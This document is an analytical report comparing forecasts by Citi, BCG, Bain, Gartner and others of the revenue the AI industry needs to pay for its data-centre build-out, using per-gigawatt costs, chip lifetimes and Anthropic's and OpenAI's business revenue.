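Citi forecasts a total of $3.3 trillion in AI revenue from 2026 to 2030, alongside $8.9 trillion of capital expenditure, according to East & Partners' *Rapid AI Adoption Lifts Citigroup Capex and Revenue Forecasts* (2026). Devdiscourse's *Citigroup Elevates AI Investment Projections Amid Rising Demand* reports that Citi had previously forecast $2.8 trillion in revenue and $8 trillion of capital expenditure for the same years.

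An earlier Citi forecast confirms that the $3.3 trillion is a total for the whole period. In 2025, Citi expected AI revenue to grow by nearly 80% a year, from $43 billion that year to $780 billion in 2030. That adds up to about $1.7 trillion from 2026 through 2030. For the total to reach $3.3 trillion, revenue in 2030 would have to be between $1.5 trillion and $1.8 trillion, depending on how early the extra growth came. Even Citi's raised forecast therefore implies 2030 revenue well below the $2.6 trillion a year that BCG says the industry would need.

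In April 2026 Citi again raised its forecast for the AI market in 2030, from $3.5 trillion to more than $4.2 trillion (Singh and Ajmera, Reuters, 28 April 2026). The portion from business customers rose from nearly $1.2 trillion to $1.9 trillion, which accounts for the whole increase. Citi said this was because companies were adopting AI for coding and automation faster than it had expected. Its main example was Anthropic, whose revenue had passed a rate of $30 billion a year by April, with about 80% coming from businesses. Anthropic's prospectus later confirmed the growth, but one very successful company is weak evidence for a worldwide forecast.

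Citi's $4.2 trillion is probably a total for several years, although the Reuters wording suggests that it is the size of the market in 2030 alone. A single-year figure would mean that Citi had more than doubled its yearly forecast in seven weeks, and the "previous" $3.5 trillion is close to the $3.3 trillion total from March. If the new figure is also a total, business customers would pay around $1 trillion in 2030. If it is for 2030 alone, they would pay $1.9 trillion that year, slightly more than BCG's estimate requires of them, and Citi would be the clearest supporter of BCG's case.

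Citi's totals are less favourable to investors than Gartner's. In Citi's March forecast, revenue is 37% of capital expenditure over the period, while the $3.6 trillion that Gartner attributes to data centres is 48% of the $7.5 trillion in Hong's article. Yet Citi told investors in March that hyperscalers' weak share prices were a buying opportunity. The two firms appear to disagree less about revenue before 2030 than about whether revenue lagging behind investment for that long is a problem.

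In a preview of its September technology conference, Citi (2026) explained its confidence by pointing to hyperscalers' unfilled orders, which stood at about $1.7 trillion at the end of June, 151% more than a year before. These orders are stronger evidence about hyperscalers' revenue than about end-market spending, because some come from model developers, which have to find buyers of their own.

Citi also expects total demand to rise as each task gets cheaper, because businesses will find enough new uses for AI. Costs are falling because new chips work faster, software can send each task to the most suitable model, and companies can choose among more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Citi sees plenty of room for growth because many large organisations still spend a small share of their technology budgets on AI, while a few leading adopters spend a much larger share.

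Its most direct answer to Gartner is that hyperscalers are earning cash returns of roughly 30% a year on the capital they invest in infrastructure. A cash return normally leaves out the equipment's loss of value, so the profit is lower. Still, chips that cost $100 million would bring in $30 million a year, more than the $27.7 million needed to earn Gartner's 12% in the earlier example. The annual return would be about 15% if the chips kept this up for five years, but only about 8% if they lasted four.

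Scarcity may also be inflating today's returns. Citi says access to the most advanced chips remains constrained, which helps those who already have them charge more. It expects the industry to add 19 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 29 in 2027 and 45 in 2028, and owners will find it harder to keep prices up as that capacity opens. Citi has also raised its forecast of AI capital expenditure, which it now expects to grow from $1 trillion this year to $3.8 trillion in 2030, about twice Gartner's figure for that year. If spending grows steadily in between, the five-year total would be about $11 trillion. The revenue needed to justify the investment has therefore risen along with the revenue Citi expects.

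### What BCG needs from companies and what Bain expects

By BCG's estimate, companies would have to pay $1.8 trillion for AI in 2030. Bain thinks they could pay $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in 2031 for the uses of AI that exist today, which is $400 billion to $800 billion short of BCG's figure.

The figures are similar enough to compare because both are yearly amounts that business customers would pay for AI. Adjusting for the year makes the difference larger. If companies' spending grew by 20% in 2031, Bain's $1.4 trillion would correspond to less than $1.2 trillion in 2030. BCG's estimate also excludes China, while Bain's probably includes it, because Bain relates its requirement to the growth of the whole world economy. Removing Chinese customers from Bain's estimate would widen the difference further.

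Bain's category, however, is narrower than BCG's, covering software development, sales, marketing, customer service and IT. If a manufacturer pays for a digital twin of its factory, Bain counts that payment under physical AI instead. BCG allots only $200 billion to its separate line for emerging technologies such as physical AI, while Bain allots $1.3 trillion to physical AI and autonomous machines together. Bain may therefore count some of what BCG expects from company budgets under other categories. If companies paid $400 billion of that $1.3 trillion for things that BCG counts as ordinary company spending, Bain's upper estimate would rise to $1.8 trillion, though still a year later than BCG's.

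BCG and Bain are closer on total revenue than on how much will come from ordinary company use. The sources Bain estimates would bring in $2.6 trillion to $3.3 trillion in 2031, enough to meet the $2.6 trillion that BCG says is needed in 2030. Bain reports a large shortfall mainly because it thinks the industry needs $6 trillion. But ordinary company use supplies 70% of BCG's total and only about 40% of Bain's, with much of the rest of Bain's coming from robots, simulations and self-driving vehicles. If those markets grow more slowly than Bain estimates, more of the cost will fall on the company technology budgets that BCG is already counting on.

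## How much revenue the build-out needs

BCG estimates that the AI industry would need $2.6 trillion a year in revenue by 2030, while Bain estimates $6 trillion a year by 2031. The estimates differ mainly in how much revenue each data centre has to bring in. The two firms expect roughly similar amounts of new capacity, and the extra year explains little of the difference. One way to judge between the estimates is to look at the cost of owning and running one gigawatt of capacity.

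### The cost of one gigawatt

In the September 2026 draft of his paper for the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt costs about $41 billion. He scales this up from a campus a fifth of that size, with about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The smaller campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure.

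Some estimates are lower than his and others are higher. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an article on Investing.com, gives $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein suspects that Nvidia based its estimate on later, more expensive chips.

*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a paper for the bank Goldman Sachs, uses assumptions that imply a cost close to Van Nieuwerburgh's. It assumes that each chip, with its share of the server, costs $80,500 and draws 3 kilowatts. Buildings cost $15 million per megawatt, and new power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt. If a sixth of the electricity goes to cooling and other overheads, a one-gigawatt campus can run about 278,000 chips and costs roughly $40 billion. Buildings account for more of this total than of Van Nieuwerburgh's, and chips for less.

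Equipment worth $28 billion costs $5.6 billion a year if it lasts five years, which is BCG's figure for chips. Lee and Greenbaum estimate that data-centre buildings last about 20 years and power infrastructure 25 or more, so the other $13 billion costs about $0.6 billion a year.

Investors also want a return on money they haven't yet got back. As with a mortgage, equal yearly payments cover both the original sum and the return on it. At a 10% return, the equipment has to bring in $7.4 billion a year instead of $5.6 billion. For the whole campus, the return adds $2.7 billion a year.

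The research group Epoch AI uses an average American industrial electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a gigawatt running at full power all year would cost about $0.7 billion. Maintenance, staff, water and local taxes might add $0.5 billion. The $0.5 billion is a guess, but doubling it would raise the total by only 5%.

| Yearly cost of a one-gigawatt campus | Billions of dollars |
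|---|---|
| Computing equipment, over 5 years | 5.6 |
| Buildings and power infrastructure, over 20 and 25 years | 0.6 |
| Return to investors at 10% | 2.7 |
| Electricity | 0.7 |
| Maintenance, staff, water and taxes | 0.5 |
| Total | 10.1 |

Epoch AI's own model gives a lower figure, about $8.5 billion a year, for a slightly larger campus. Its gigawatt counts only the power that reaches the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads bring the total to 1.14 gigawatts. That makes the cost about $7.5 billion a year per gigawatt drawn from the grid. Epoch AI also assumes Nvidia's older GB200 chips, a lower average electricity load and a slightly lower yearly charge for equipment (24 cents per dollar spent, compared with 26 in the table). A reasonable range for the cost of computing alone is therefore $7.5 billion to $10 billion a year per gigawatt.

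### What BCG's $15 billion has to cover

BCG estimates that a gigawatt of capacity opening in 2026 must earn about $15 billion. Estrada doesn't give a period for this figure, but BCG must mean $15 billion a year, because a one-time sum of $15 billion would repay little more than a third of the cost of building the campus, even before electricity costs.

*AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that supports reading BCG's figure as yearly. Cahn, an investor, doubles a year's capital expenditure to find the revenue that the new capacity must earn from end customers over its lifetime. The doubling allows for a combined margin of 50% for the hyperscaler and the company selling the AI product. By this rule, a $41 billion campus would have to earn $82 billion. BCG's $15 billion a year comes to $75 billion over the five years that BCG expects chips to last, which is close to the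 $82 billion.

If the campus costs about $10 billion a year, BCG's figure leaves about $5 billion for everything else. The largest item is probably developing the models, which means paying researchers and buying data. The $5 billion also has to cover sales staff, customer support, corporate taxes, the developer's own profit, and computing capacity that earns nothing directly. A campus that spends six months training a new model has no customers during that time, and free chatbot users also take up computing power.

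Five billion dollars doesn't look like a lot to cover all this. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If every developer had the same ratio, a gigawatt costing $10.1 billion a year would have to bring in over $18 billion. However, Anthropic's ratio has been falling quickly, and its bills include any profit its suppliers make above 10%. With Epoch AI's lower cost figure, the same ratio gives less than $14 billion. BCG's $15 billion is therefore plausible but leaves little room for error.

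### How many gigawatts $2.6 trillion would support

At $15 billion a year per gigawatt, BCG's $2.6 trillion corresponds to about 173 gigawatts. Bain's nearly 150 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030 would need about $2.25 trillion a year at the same rate. The two firms seem to be describing build-outs of similar size.

The two figures match only loosely, because 173 gigawatts would be all the AI capacity earning money outside China, old and new, while Bain counts only additions and probably includes China. BCG's *Powering AI through grid-positive data centers* (Brijs, Geerinck and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that data centre capacity outside China will grow from 84 gigawatts in 2025 to 210 in 2030. That forecast excludes cryptocurrency but includes ordinary data centres that run websites and company software. For AI to use 173 of the 210 gigawatts, it would need all the growth and more than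 half of the 2025 capacity.

AI probably had much less than that. *Data Center Outlook*, by the property services firm JLL, puts AI at about a quarter of data-centre workloads in 2025, or very roughly 21 of BCG's 84 gigawatts. Adding all 126 gigawatts of growth brings AI to 147 gigawatts, and each gigawatt would have to earn about $17.5 billion a year to reach BCG's total.

Rising costs could explain part of the increase. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the rise in construction costs at about 4% a year, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, a Chinese article about a Brookings podcast. At that rate, a gigawatt that costs $15 billion if it opens in 2026 would cost $17.5 billion if it opened in 2030. The average for all the capacity in use in 2030 would be lower, since most of it would have opened earlier.

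Capacity forecasts also differ a good deal. JLL expects only about 100 gigawatts of new data centres of every kind from 2026 through 2030. A gigawatt that opens in December 2030 will earn almost nothing that year. Some forecasters measure the power a site draws and others the power its computers use, a difference of 14% to 20%. The division is also not an independent check on BCG's total, because BCG may have calculated the $2.6 trillion from capacity and revenue per gigawatt.

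The same division is still useful for Bain's estimate. If 150 gigawatts open by 2030 and Bain's $1.5 trillion of spending in 2031 adds another 37, the required revenue of $6 trillion is $32 billion per gigawatt. The 37 is generous, because some of that spending goes on upgrades. Including the roughly 80 gigawatts of data centres that already existed worldwide lowers the figure to about $22 billion, which is still about 50% higher than BCG's. Bain's higher total therefore comes mostly from requiring more revenue per gigawatt.

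### How long chips keep earning

Lee and Greenbaum call the useful life of chips the most influential variable in the scale of AI investment. Chip life has a similar effect on required revenue. The next table varies only the life of the computing equipment, and the last column keeps BCG's 173 gigawatts and other costs unchanged.

| Life of equipment | Cost of one gigawatt, billions of dollars a year | BCG's required revenue, trillions of dollars a year |
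|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| 7 years | 8.5 | 2.3 |

If equipment lasts three years instead of five, the yearly cost of a gigawatt rises by nearly $4 billion, while if it lasts seven, the cost falls by only $1.6 billion. Epoch AI's estimates are lopsided in the same way, at $13 billion a year for a three-year life and $7 billion for a seven-year life. A builder who is unsure whether chips will last three years or seven should therefore plan for a higher yearly cost than the cost at the five-year average.

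The investment firm Research Affiliates argues in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* that hyperscalers are too optimistic in spreading the cost of servers over five to six years. Nvidia now releases new chips every year, and each generation does much more computing per watt. The firm considers a chip obsolete once it no longer earns enough to cover depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital.

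That is the right test of whether buying a chip was a good idea, but it is too strict for deciding when to switch one off. The owner has already spent the purchase price, so they gain by keeping the chip for as long as it earns more than it costs to run. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, which costs about 13 cents an hour at Epoch AI's electricity price. Its April 2026 rent of $2.64 an hour could fall by 90% and still cover the electricity.

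A shortage of power can make it worth replacing chips that still cover their running costs. Suppose a site can't get a larger grid connection. Its old chips bring in $2 billion a year, and new ones would bring in $10 billion from the same gigawatt. New equipment costs $7.4 billion a year including the return, so replacing the old chips leaves the owner about $0.6 billion a year better off. Van Nieuwerburgh treats access to power as a main constraint on new data centres, so owners of sites without spare power may retire chips early.

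Lee and Greenbaum think the old chips needn't be scrapped and could move to less demanding work, such as answering simple queries, producing synthetic training data or serving emerging markets. They find that rents for the H100 and the older A100 are still high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. The A100 came out in 2020, so its rents are evidence that a chip can keep earning for that long. But they add that the rents may reflect today's extreme shortage of computing power. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Van Nieuwerburgh, who says high prices during a shortage can't show what prices will be once the data centres now under construction open.

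Five years therefore looks defensible for chips already in use but less safe for chips installed in 2028, because those will face far more competition when they are old.

The calculation so far also assumes that a chip earns the same amount each year for five years, which is unlikely. With level earnings, the equipment in a one-gigawatt campus would need to bring in $7.4 billion a year to earn a 10% return. If the price of computing fell by 20% a year, the equipment would need to bring in $10.5 billion in its first year to earn the same return, and its revenue would fall to $4.3 billion by the fifth. Most of the equipment in a fast-growing industry is new, so the revenue required in 2030 could be a good deal higher than it would be with level earnings.

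### The return, the price of chips and delays

Tripling the return that investors demand, from 5% to 15%, raises the annual cost of a gigawatt by only a third, from $8.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Gartner's hurdle rate of 12% gives $10.7 billion. Investors get two-thirds of their money back within five years, so a higher rate has little time to compound. The rate would matter much more for a dam or a railway, where investors wait longer to be repaid.

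Construction costs have a larger effect. If a gigawatt cost $55 billion to build, the middle of Nvidia's range, and the mix of equipment and buildings stayed the same, the yearly cost would rise from $10.1 billion to about $13 billion. At Bernstein's figure of $35 billion, it would fall to just under $9 billion.

Costs could also fall if data centres used fewer Nvidia chips. Lee and Greenbaum put Nvidia's gross margin on data-centre chips at roughly 75%, so each chip costs Nvidia about a quarter of its selling price to make. Hyperscalers therefore have a strong reason to design their own. If custom chips cut the equipment bill by a quarter, a gigawatt would cost $1.8 billion less each year. Total required revenue might not fall, though, because Lee and Greenbaum's baseline assumes that people use more computing when it gets cheaper. The industry would then build more gigawatts, each needing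 less revenue.

Delays also raise costs, and how much depends largely on what arrives first. If the building and its power infrastructure wait a year for chips, the yearly cost rises by only about $0.15 billion, because the owner can spread the lost interest over decades. If the chips wait a year for electricity, they have only four of their five years left, and the yearly cost rises by $2.3 billion. Lee and Greenbaum think bottlenecks mostly stretch out the build-out without changing its overall size. That may be true of total investment, but the owner still has less time to recover the cost of chips that sat idle.

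Changing these assumptions one at a time gives yearly costs of roughly $8.5 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt. No single change raises BCG's $15 billion to the $22 billion to $32 billion implied by Bain's estimate.

### Capital spending as a share of revenue

Bain & Company divides yearly capital expenditure by its 25% ratio instead of adding up costs in this way. It expects spending of $1.5 trillion in 2031, close to the $1.6 trillion in Lee and Greenbaum's baseline for the same year. The table shows the revenue that other ratios would give.

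| Capital expenditure as a share of revenue | Revenue needed for $1.5 trillion of spending, trillions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| 25% | 6.0 |
| 42% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 3.0 |
| 58% | 2.6 |

BCG's $2.6 trillion would support the spending Bain forecasts only if the industry put 58% of its revenue into new data centres and equipment. A lower spending forecast would narrow the gap. In *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026), S&P Global expects suppliers of AI hardware, software and rented computing to take in $1.2 trillion in 2030. If that were 25% of the industry's revenue, the industry would need $4.8 trillion. However, the $1.2 trillion isn't purely capital expenditure, because it includes some rental and software.

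Young industries invest far more than 25% of their revenue because they are building for customers they don't yet have. The podcast host Dwarkesh (2025) estimated in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that Amazon, Microsoft and others were spending around $100 billion in 2025 on data centres for OpenAI and Anthropic, or 500% of the $20 billion the two developers were together on track to earn. Bain's method would wrongly imply that the two needed $400 billion of revenue that year.

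The ratio should fall as growth slows. Suppose every gigawatt costs $41 billion to build, its equipment lasts five years, and it earns BCG's $15 billion a year. If capacity isn't growing, owners only replace equipment as it wears out.

| Yearly growth in capacity | Capital expenditure per gigawatt in use, billions of dollars a year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 42% |
| 13% | 8.7 | 58% |
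| 30% | 11.9 | 79% |

A ratio of 58% therefore suits an industry whose capacity is growing by about 13% a year. That growth rate is a reasonable guess for the early 2030s, because Brijs and colleagues expect all data centres outside China to grow by 20% a year until 2030, and growth will presumably slow at some point.

Bain's 25% would be low even for an industry that had stopped growing. Owners would have to replace $6.2 billion of assets per gigawatt each year, and that would be a quarter of revenue only if each gigawatt earned $25 billion. Older cloud businesses could manage with 25% partly because they spent less of their money on expensive, short-lived chips. They also sold a lot of software and services on top of the hardware. If AI companies end up doing the same, they may well earn $25 billion per gigawatt, but they could cover their costs with less. Bain's $6 trillion is best understood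 as the revenue at which the AI industry would resemble an established cloud business.

BCG's ratio may leave almost no cash for investors while the industry is growing. When capacity grows by 13% a year, the $15 billion of revenue from each gigawatt has to cover $8.7 billion of capital expenditure and $1.2 billion of running costs. If developing models and other expenses take the remaining $5 billion, investors earn their 10% only through the rising value of the data centres they own, and have to wait until growth slows to be paid. If chips then turn out to last only three years, investors will never receive much of that money.

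If the industry spends $1.5 trillion a year, needing annual revenue of $2.6 trillion to $3.6 trillion is more consistent with the cost of a gigawatt than needing $6 trillion. The lower figure assumes that growth continues, and the upper figure assumes that the industry spends the same amount every year just to maintain what it has. Cahn's doubling rule, applied to steady spending of $1.5 trillion, gives $3 trillion. All of these figures assume that chips last about five years.

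### The Columbia model

Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, has also used his construction costs to estimate the required revenue. EconoTimes reports that the October 2026 version of his model puts it at $3.55 trillion a year for American AI capacity built by 2032, once the data centres are fully in operation.

Van Nieuwerburgh's calculation covers nearly $9 trillion of investment in the United States from 2025 through 2032 and 188 gigawatts of additional capacity. He assumes that computing equipment lasts six years and that investors want a 10% return on all the money invested, without counting any gain from borrowing. He also assumes an operating cash-flow margin of 50%, which means that half of revenue is left to repay the investment after the costs of running the business.

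These assumptions are enough to reproduce his result. If equipment lasts six years, and buildings and power last 20 and 25 years as before, each dollar invested has to bring in about 19 cents a year. On $9 trillion, that is $1.74 trillion a year. Only half of revenue is available to cover this, so revenue has to be about $3.5 trillion a year.

The margin matters as much as the life of the chips. If only a third of revenue is left after operating costs, the required revenue rises to $5.38 trillion. If equipment lasts three years instead of six, it rises to $5.7 trillion. Either change alone would bring Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for the United States close to Bain's for the whole world.

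A data centre on its own would have a margin of almost 90%, because electricity and staff are cheap compared with chips. Van Nieuwerburgh's 50% must therefore allow for developers' costs too, which makes his figure roughly comparable with BCG's. BCG's $15 billion implies a margin of about 59%, if the campus costs what Van Nieuwerburgh estimates. The right margin is hard to know, because developers are still changing how much they spend on research and how much they charge.

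The October figure revises the work Van Nieuwerburgh presented at Brookings, so it shouldn't count as an independent estimate. Both versions use the $8.2 billion campus. The September version had 183 gigawatts opening by 2032, $10.3 trillion of investment and required revenue of $3.725 trillion. Its investment total included money spent by 2032 on another 118 gigawatts that would open later. In October he left out the projects opening later and allowed for cancelled and smaller projects, so investment fell by more than a tenth while required revenue fell by only 5%. He also issued the paper as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 5 October. His March draft had simply multiplied the cost of the campus to reach $8.2 trillion for 200 gigawatts.

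His requirement is about $19 billion per gigawatt, between BCG's figure and Bain's. At BCG's $15 billion, his 188 gigawatts would need $2.8 trillion. The other $0.7 trillion or so of his total comes from higher construction costs and a lower margin, partly offset by the longer life of his equipment.

In the September draft, investment averages 3.6% of American GDP a year, compared with the average of about 2.2% that Xu reports for the railway boom of 1870 to 1890. The draft implies an average GDP of about $35 trillion over the period, so revenue of $3.55 trillion would equal about a tenth of American GDP, although foreign customers would pay part of it.

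### The estimates compared

Some published totals are yearly and others cover several years, so they are easy to misuse. Cahn's $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year of data-centre spending must earn over the life of the data centres, or about $300 billion a year for five years. His lifetime total for everything built since ChatGPT appeared is roughly $3 trillion. Bain's estimates use the 25% ratio instead of an explicit rate of return.

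| Estimate | Revenue needed, trillions of dollars | Year or period | Region | Basis | Assumed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan | 0.65 | Current investments | World | Yearly | 10% |
| Bain, 2025 report | 2.0 | 2030 | World | Yearly | None stated; 25% ratio |
| BCG | 2.6 | 2030 | World without China | Yearly | Included; no rate reported |
| Columbia model, October 2026 | 3.55 | Capacity built by 2032, once mature | United States | Yearly | 10%, before borrowing |
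| Bain, 2026 report | 6.0 | 2031 | World | Yearly | None stated; 25% ratio |
| Cahn | 1.5 | Spending at the 2026 rate | World | Lifetime of one year's investment | None stated; 50% margin |
| Gartner | 8.5 | Through 2030 | World | Cumulative | 12% |

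## Whether companies will spend $1.8 trillion a year on AI

Most forecasts of what companies will spend on AI around 2030 fall between $1 trillion and $1.4 trillion, while BCG says the industry would need $1.8 trillion from them. The real shortfall is probably larger, because the forecasts include consultants' fees and other spending that does little to pay for data centres. BCG's best evidence is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales to companies grew much faster in the third quarter of 2026 than these forecasts assume. But OpenAI's growth stalled in the autumn, and some large customers have begun to limit what their staff can use.

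### What forecasters expect companies to spend

The world's IT market grew by 14% in 2025, the most since 1996, according to IDC, but a good part of that growth came from the build-out itself. IDC expects companies to spend $400 billion on AI platforms and services in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2029, an increase of 36% a year. One more year at that rate would bring their spending to about $1.36 trillion in 2030.

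IDC's $400 billion is well above the $230 billion implied by BCG's statement that AI takes 5% of technology budgets today. IDC probably includes more ordinary software with AI features, and more of the fees for installing it. Spending would have to grow by 46% a year to get from $400 billion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, compared with 67% from BCG's starting point. But the 46% rate understates the growth needed, because it compares a broad count in 2026 with a narrower one in 2030.

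Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, seems to support BCG. Its *US AI is reshaping the composition of enterprise tech spending* (2026) forecasts that American companies' AI spending will rise from $230 billion to over $1.75 trillion by 2030, or 22% of their technology spending. (The $230 billion matches the worldwide figure calculated from BCG's 5% only by coincidence.) American companies alone would then spend almost as much as BCG's estimate requires from all companies outside China.

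But "2030" is probably a mistake for 2035. Oxford Economics' *The AI share of enterprise tech budgets is set to rise sharply* (2026), published two weeks later, forecasts about $3 trillion of AI spending worldwide by 2035, with about 49% of it in the United States. American spending would then be roughly $1.5 trillion in 2035, less than the earlier briefing gives for 2030. The earlier figures also imply that American companies would spend $8 trillion on all technology in 2030, about three-quarters of the world total that the later figures suggest for that year.

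The worldwide forecast is the safer one to use. In it, spending starts at $340 billion in 2025 and grows by more than 30% a year through 2028. If spending grows by 30% a year until then, and afterwards at the steady rate needed to reach the forecast $3 trillion in 2035, companies would spend about $1.1 trillion in 2030, China included. Oxford Economics counts software, cloud services, devices, AI-ready hardware and IT services, and expects IT services to account for $1.1 trillion of the 2035 total. The forecast therefore includes consultants' fees, little of which reaches the owners of data centres.

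| Source | What the figure covers | Billions of dollars in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| BCG's requirement | Companies outside China | 1,800 |
| IDC | AI platforms and services for companies | 1,360 (extended from 1,000 in 2029) |
| Bain | Companies' existing uses of AI | 1,000 to 1,400 (in 2031) |
| Oxford Economics | AI-related technology and IT services for companies | 1,100 (interpolated) |
| ABI Research | Generative AI for companies | 220 |

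The lowest forecast already looks out of date. ABI Research's *Enterprise Gen AI Spending* forecasts that spending will grow 28% a year to almost $220 billion in 2030, which implies about $80 billion in 2026. By the third quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI alone were selling to companies at nearly that annual rate.

*AI Earnings Impact Stalls at 37% Despite $2.59T Spend* (Blake, 2026) reports that Gartner expects total AI spending of $2.59 trillion in 2026. This is almost exactly BCG's $2.6 trillion, but it does not mean that customers already pay what the industry would need in 2030. Gartner adds up purchases along the whole supply chain, including the servers and other equipment that hyperscalers buy for their data centres. Much of its total is therefore the cost of the build-out, while BCG's total is the money that would have to pay for it. IDC's smaller total for 2026 also includes much more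 than companies' spending, which accounts for $400 billion of the $940 billion.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn from companies

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when it was 47% higher than in the previous quarter. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimates that roughly 80% of the company's revenue comes from business customers.

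OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, as The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported. It was also nearly three times as much as a year before, according to Kitson's *OpenAI sees quarterly revenue rise by nearly 50% to $10bn* (2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that companies and consumers each supply about half of revenue, and that revenue from companies had doubled in three months (Eastmoney's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026)). By those figures, companies would account for about $2.5 billion of the roughly $3.3 billion increase since the second quarter.

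Together the two developers were selling to companies at a rate of about $75 billion a year. The table shows how fast spending would have to grow from that figure, and from the two broader estimates, to reach $1.8 trillion in 2030.

| Starting point in 2026 | Billions of dollars a year | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales to companies | 75 | 121% |
| AI's share of technology budgets, from BCG's 5% | 230 | 67% |
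| IDC's count of companies' AI spending | 400 | 46% |

Anthropic and OpenAI would need to grow by 121% a year only if they received the entire $1.8 trillion. Google, Microsoft and many software firms also sell AI to companies, so the growth the two need is lower. Both were growing far faster than 121% a year in the third quarter. A rise of 47% in three months, if it continued, would multiply revenue by more than four in a year.

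It is unlikely to continue. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue between the first and second quarters and $5.4 billion between the second and third. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, First Read* that the third quarter was the first in which it added fewer dollars than in the one before. If it kept adding $5.4 billion every quarter, its revenue in 2030 would be about $400 billion, and companies would pay some $320 billion of that, less than a fifth of BCG's requirement. Assuming a fixed dollar increase is pessimistic for a company whose revenue has so far compounded. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates in its profile *Anthropic* that annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, a pace of about 130% a year.

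OpenAI's growth has slowed much more abruptly. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its own target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Insiders blamed customers who had not increased their spending, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Forlini also mentions the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model and strong competition from Anthropic and Google. Two months is a short time to judge, and total company spending on AI may still be rising quickly if customers have moved to a rival.

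Annualised revenue is an imprecise measure. It extends sales over a short period to a full year, and OpenAI adds a projection of how much customers will use. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's figure was nearing $70 billion. By November the company put it at $50 billion, partly because of different accounting, according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. The lower figure fits the quarterly results better. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter equals $40 billion a year, and with revenue growing so fast, the annual rate at the end of the quarter would be about a fifth higher, or nearly $50 billion.

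Cloud providers also earn a lot from AI, but their revenue is much harder to use as a measure of company demand. S&P Global puts the 2025 revenue of AI infrastructure suppliers, including those that rent out computing power, at $337 billion, but model developers and hyperscalers were among the biggest buyers. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion in the third quarter, and most of that is revenue for its suppliers. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports that the company's infrastructure commitments had reached $895.4 billion. Google and the chip designer Broadcom account for nearly a third of this, and Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX for more than $100 billion each.

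Part of a single sale can also be counted twice. Companies often buy Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through a cloud provider's marketplace, and Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic records these sales gross. If a company pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20 (an invented share), Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and treats the $20 as a cost. If the provider's $20 is then added to Anthropic's $100, the total is $120, which is $20 more than the customer paid.

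### Companies that have limited their use

*AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* (Capelouto, 2026) describes two consulting firms' reports from the autumn of 2026. The reports mark a shift among executives, many of whom now ask whether they can keep paying for AI rather than whether it works. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said businesses had been surprised by their AI bills. Some customers had joked to him that they used all of their 2026 AI budget in the first quarter.

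Some of these bills came from carelessness. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) describes a company that spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set limits on its employees' Claude licences. The story comes from an unnamed consultant about an unnamed client, so it is weak evidence of how common such bills are. More usefully, the article quotes Uber's chief operating officer, who found AI costs "harder to justify."

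Commentators cite Microsoft's cut most often. According to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude*, Microsoft executives projected earlier in 2026 how much the company would spend on Anthropic's technology for its own staff. Sina Finance's *微软将内部Claude 使用支出削减三分之一* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the spending said the projection was at least $1 billion a year, but only one of them said Microsoft had since cut the budget by more than a third. Later articles repeat this report without independently confirming it. The cut is measured from a projection, so Microsoft may never have spent at the higher rate.

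Other reports support the direction of the change more than its size. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Microsoft was cancelling licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, six months after opening it to thousands of employees. In August the company set new limits on its engineers' use of tokens, according to *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026).

One of Microsoft's limits is so high that only the heaviest users can have noticed it. Sina Finance reports that the company's cloud and AI division lowered most employees' monthly allowance from $100,000 of AI use to about $10,000. With more than 60,000 employees, the division could still use over $7 billion of AI a year within the new limit, about seven times the projected Claude bill for the whole company.

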